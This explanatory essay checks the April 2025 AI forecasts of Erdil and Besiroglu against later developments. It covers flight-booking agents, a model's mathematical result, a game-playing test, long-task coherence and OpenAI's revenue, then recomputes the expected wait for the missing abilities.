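In April 2025, Erdil and Besiroglu also listed what machines couldn't yet do and what would change their minds, so we can compare their list with what has happened since. The easiest item was booking a flight, which Erdil said AI systems couldn't do properly but probably would by the end of the year. In July 2025, OpenAI released an agent that it said could plan and book travel. That is the company's description of its own product, and Erdil had already said that success would mean little, since booking flights is only a small part of anyone's job.

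Mathematics has changed the most. Erdil said he had never seen a reasoning model come up with a mathematical concept that a mathematician would find even slightly interesting. He found it remarkable that models knew so much yet never noticed that something in one field resembled something in another. OpenAI's model clearly made this kind of connection in its unit-distance result, where it applied tools from algebraic number theory that nobody had used successfully on the problem, though it's debatable whether it invented a concept. Soon afterwards, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures.

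Besiroglu's test of an unfamiliar video game is still only partly met, because GPT-5.6 Sol beat a new game, Slay the Spire 2, that is a sequel. He also wanted to see machines complete very long tasks in many kinds of work, not just software. METR's time horizons can't settle whether they can, because they come mostly from software tasks. Agents also attempted two unpublished research projects, but their work didn't satisfy the papers' authors.

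His last test was revenue. He said that $500 billion a year for OpenAI would change his mind, but that $100 billion, which he gave perhaps a 40 percent chance, wouldn't change it much. Axios reported in September 2026, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year. That is about a seventh of $500 billion, but up from about $20 billion at the end of 2025.

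The results don't show whether any of the three missing abilities has arrived. If none has, the formula still gives an average wait of nine years from today, because it doesn't account for the twenty months of progress since the interview. If coherence over long tasks now counts as solved, two abilities remain, the average wait falls to six years, and the chance of getting both within five years is 50 percent. A forecaster who looks mainly at software could reasonably count coherence as solved, but one who looks at research or office work probably wouldn't.
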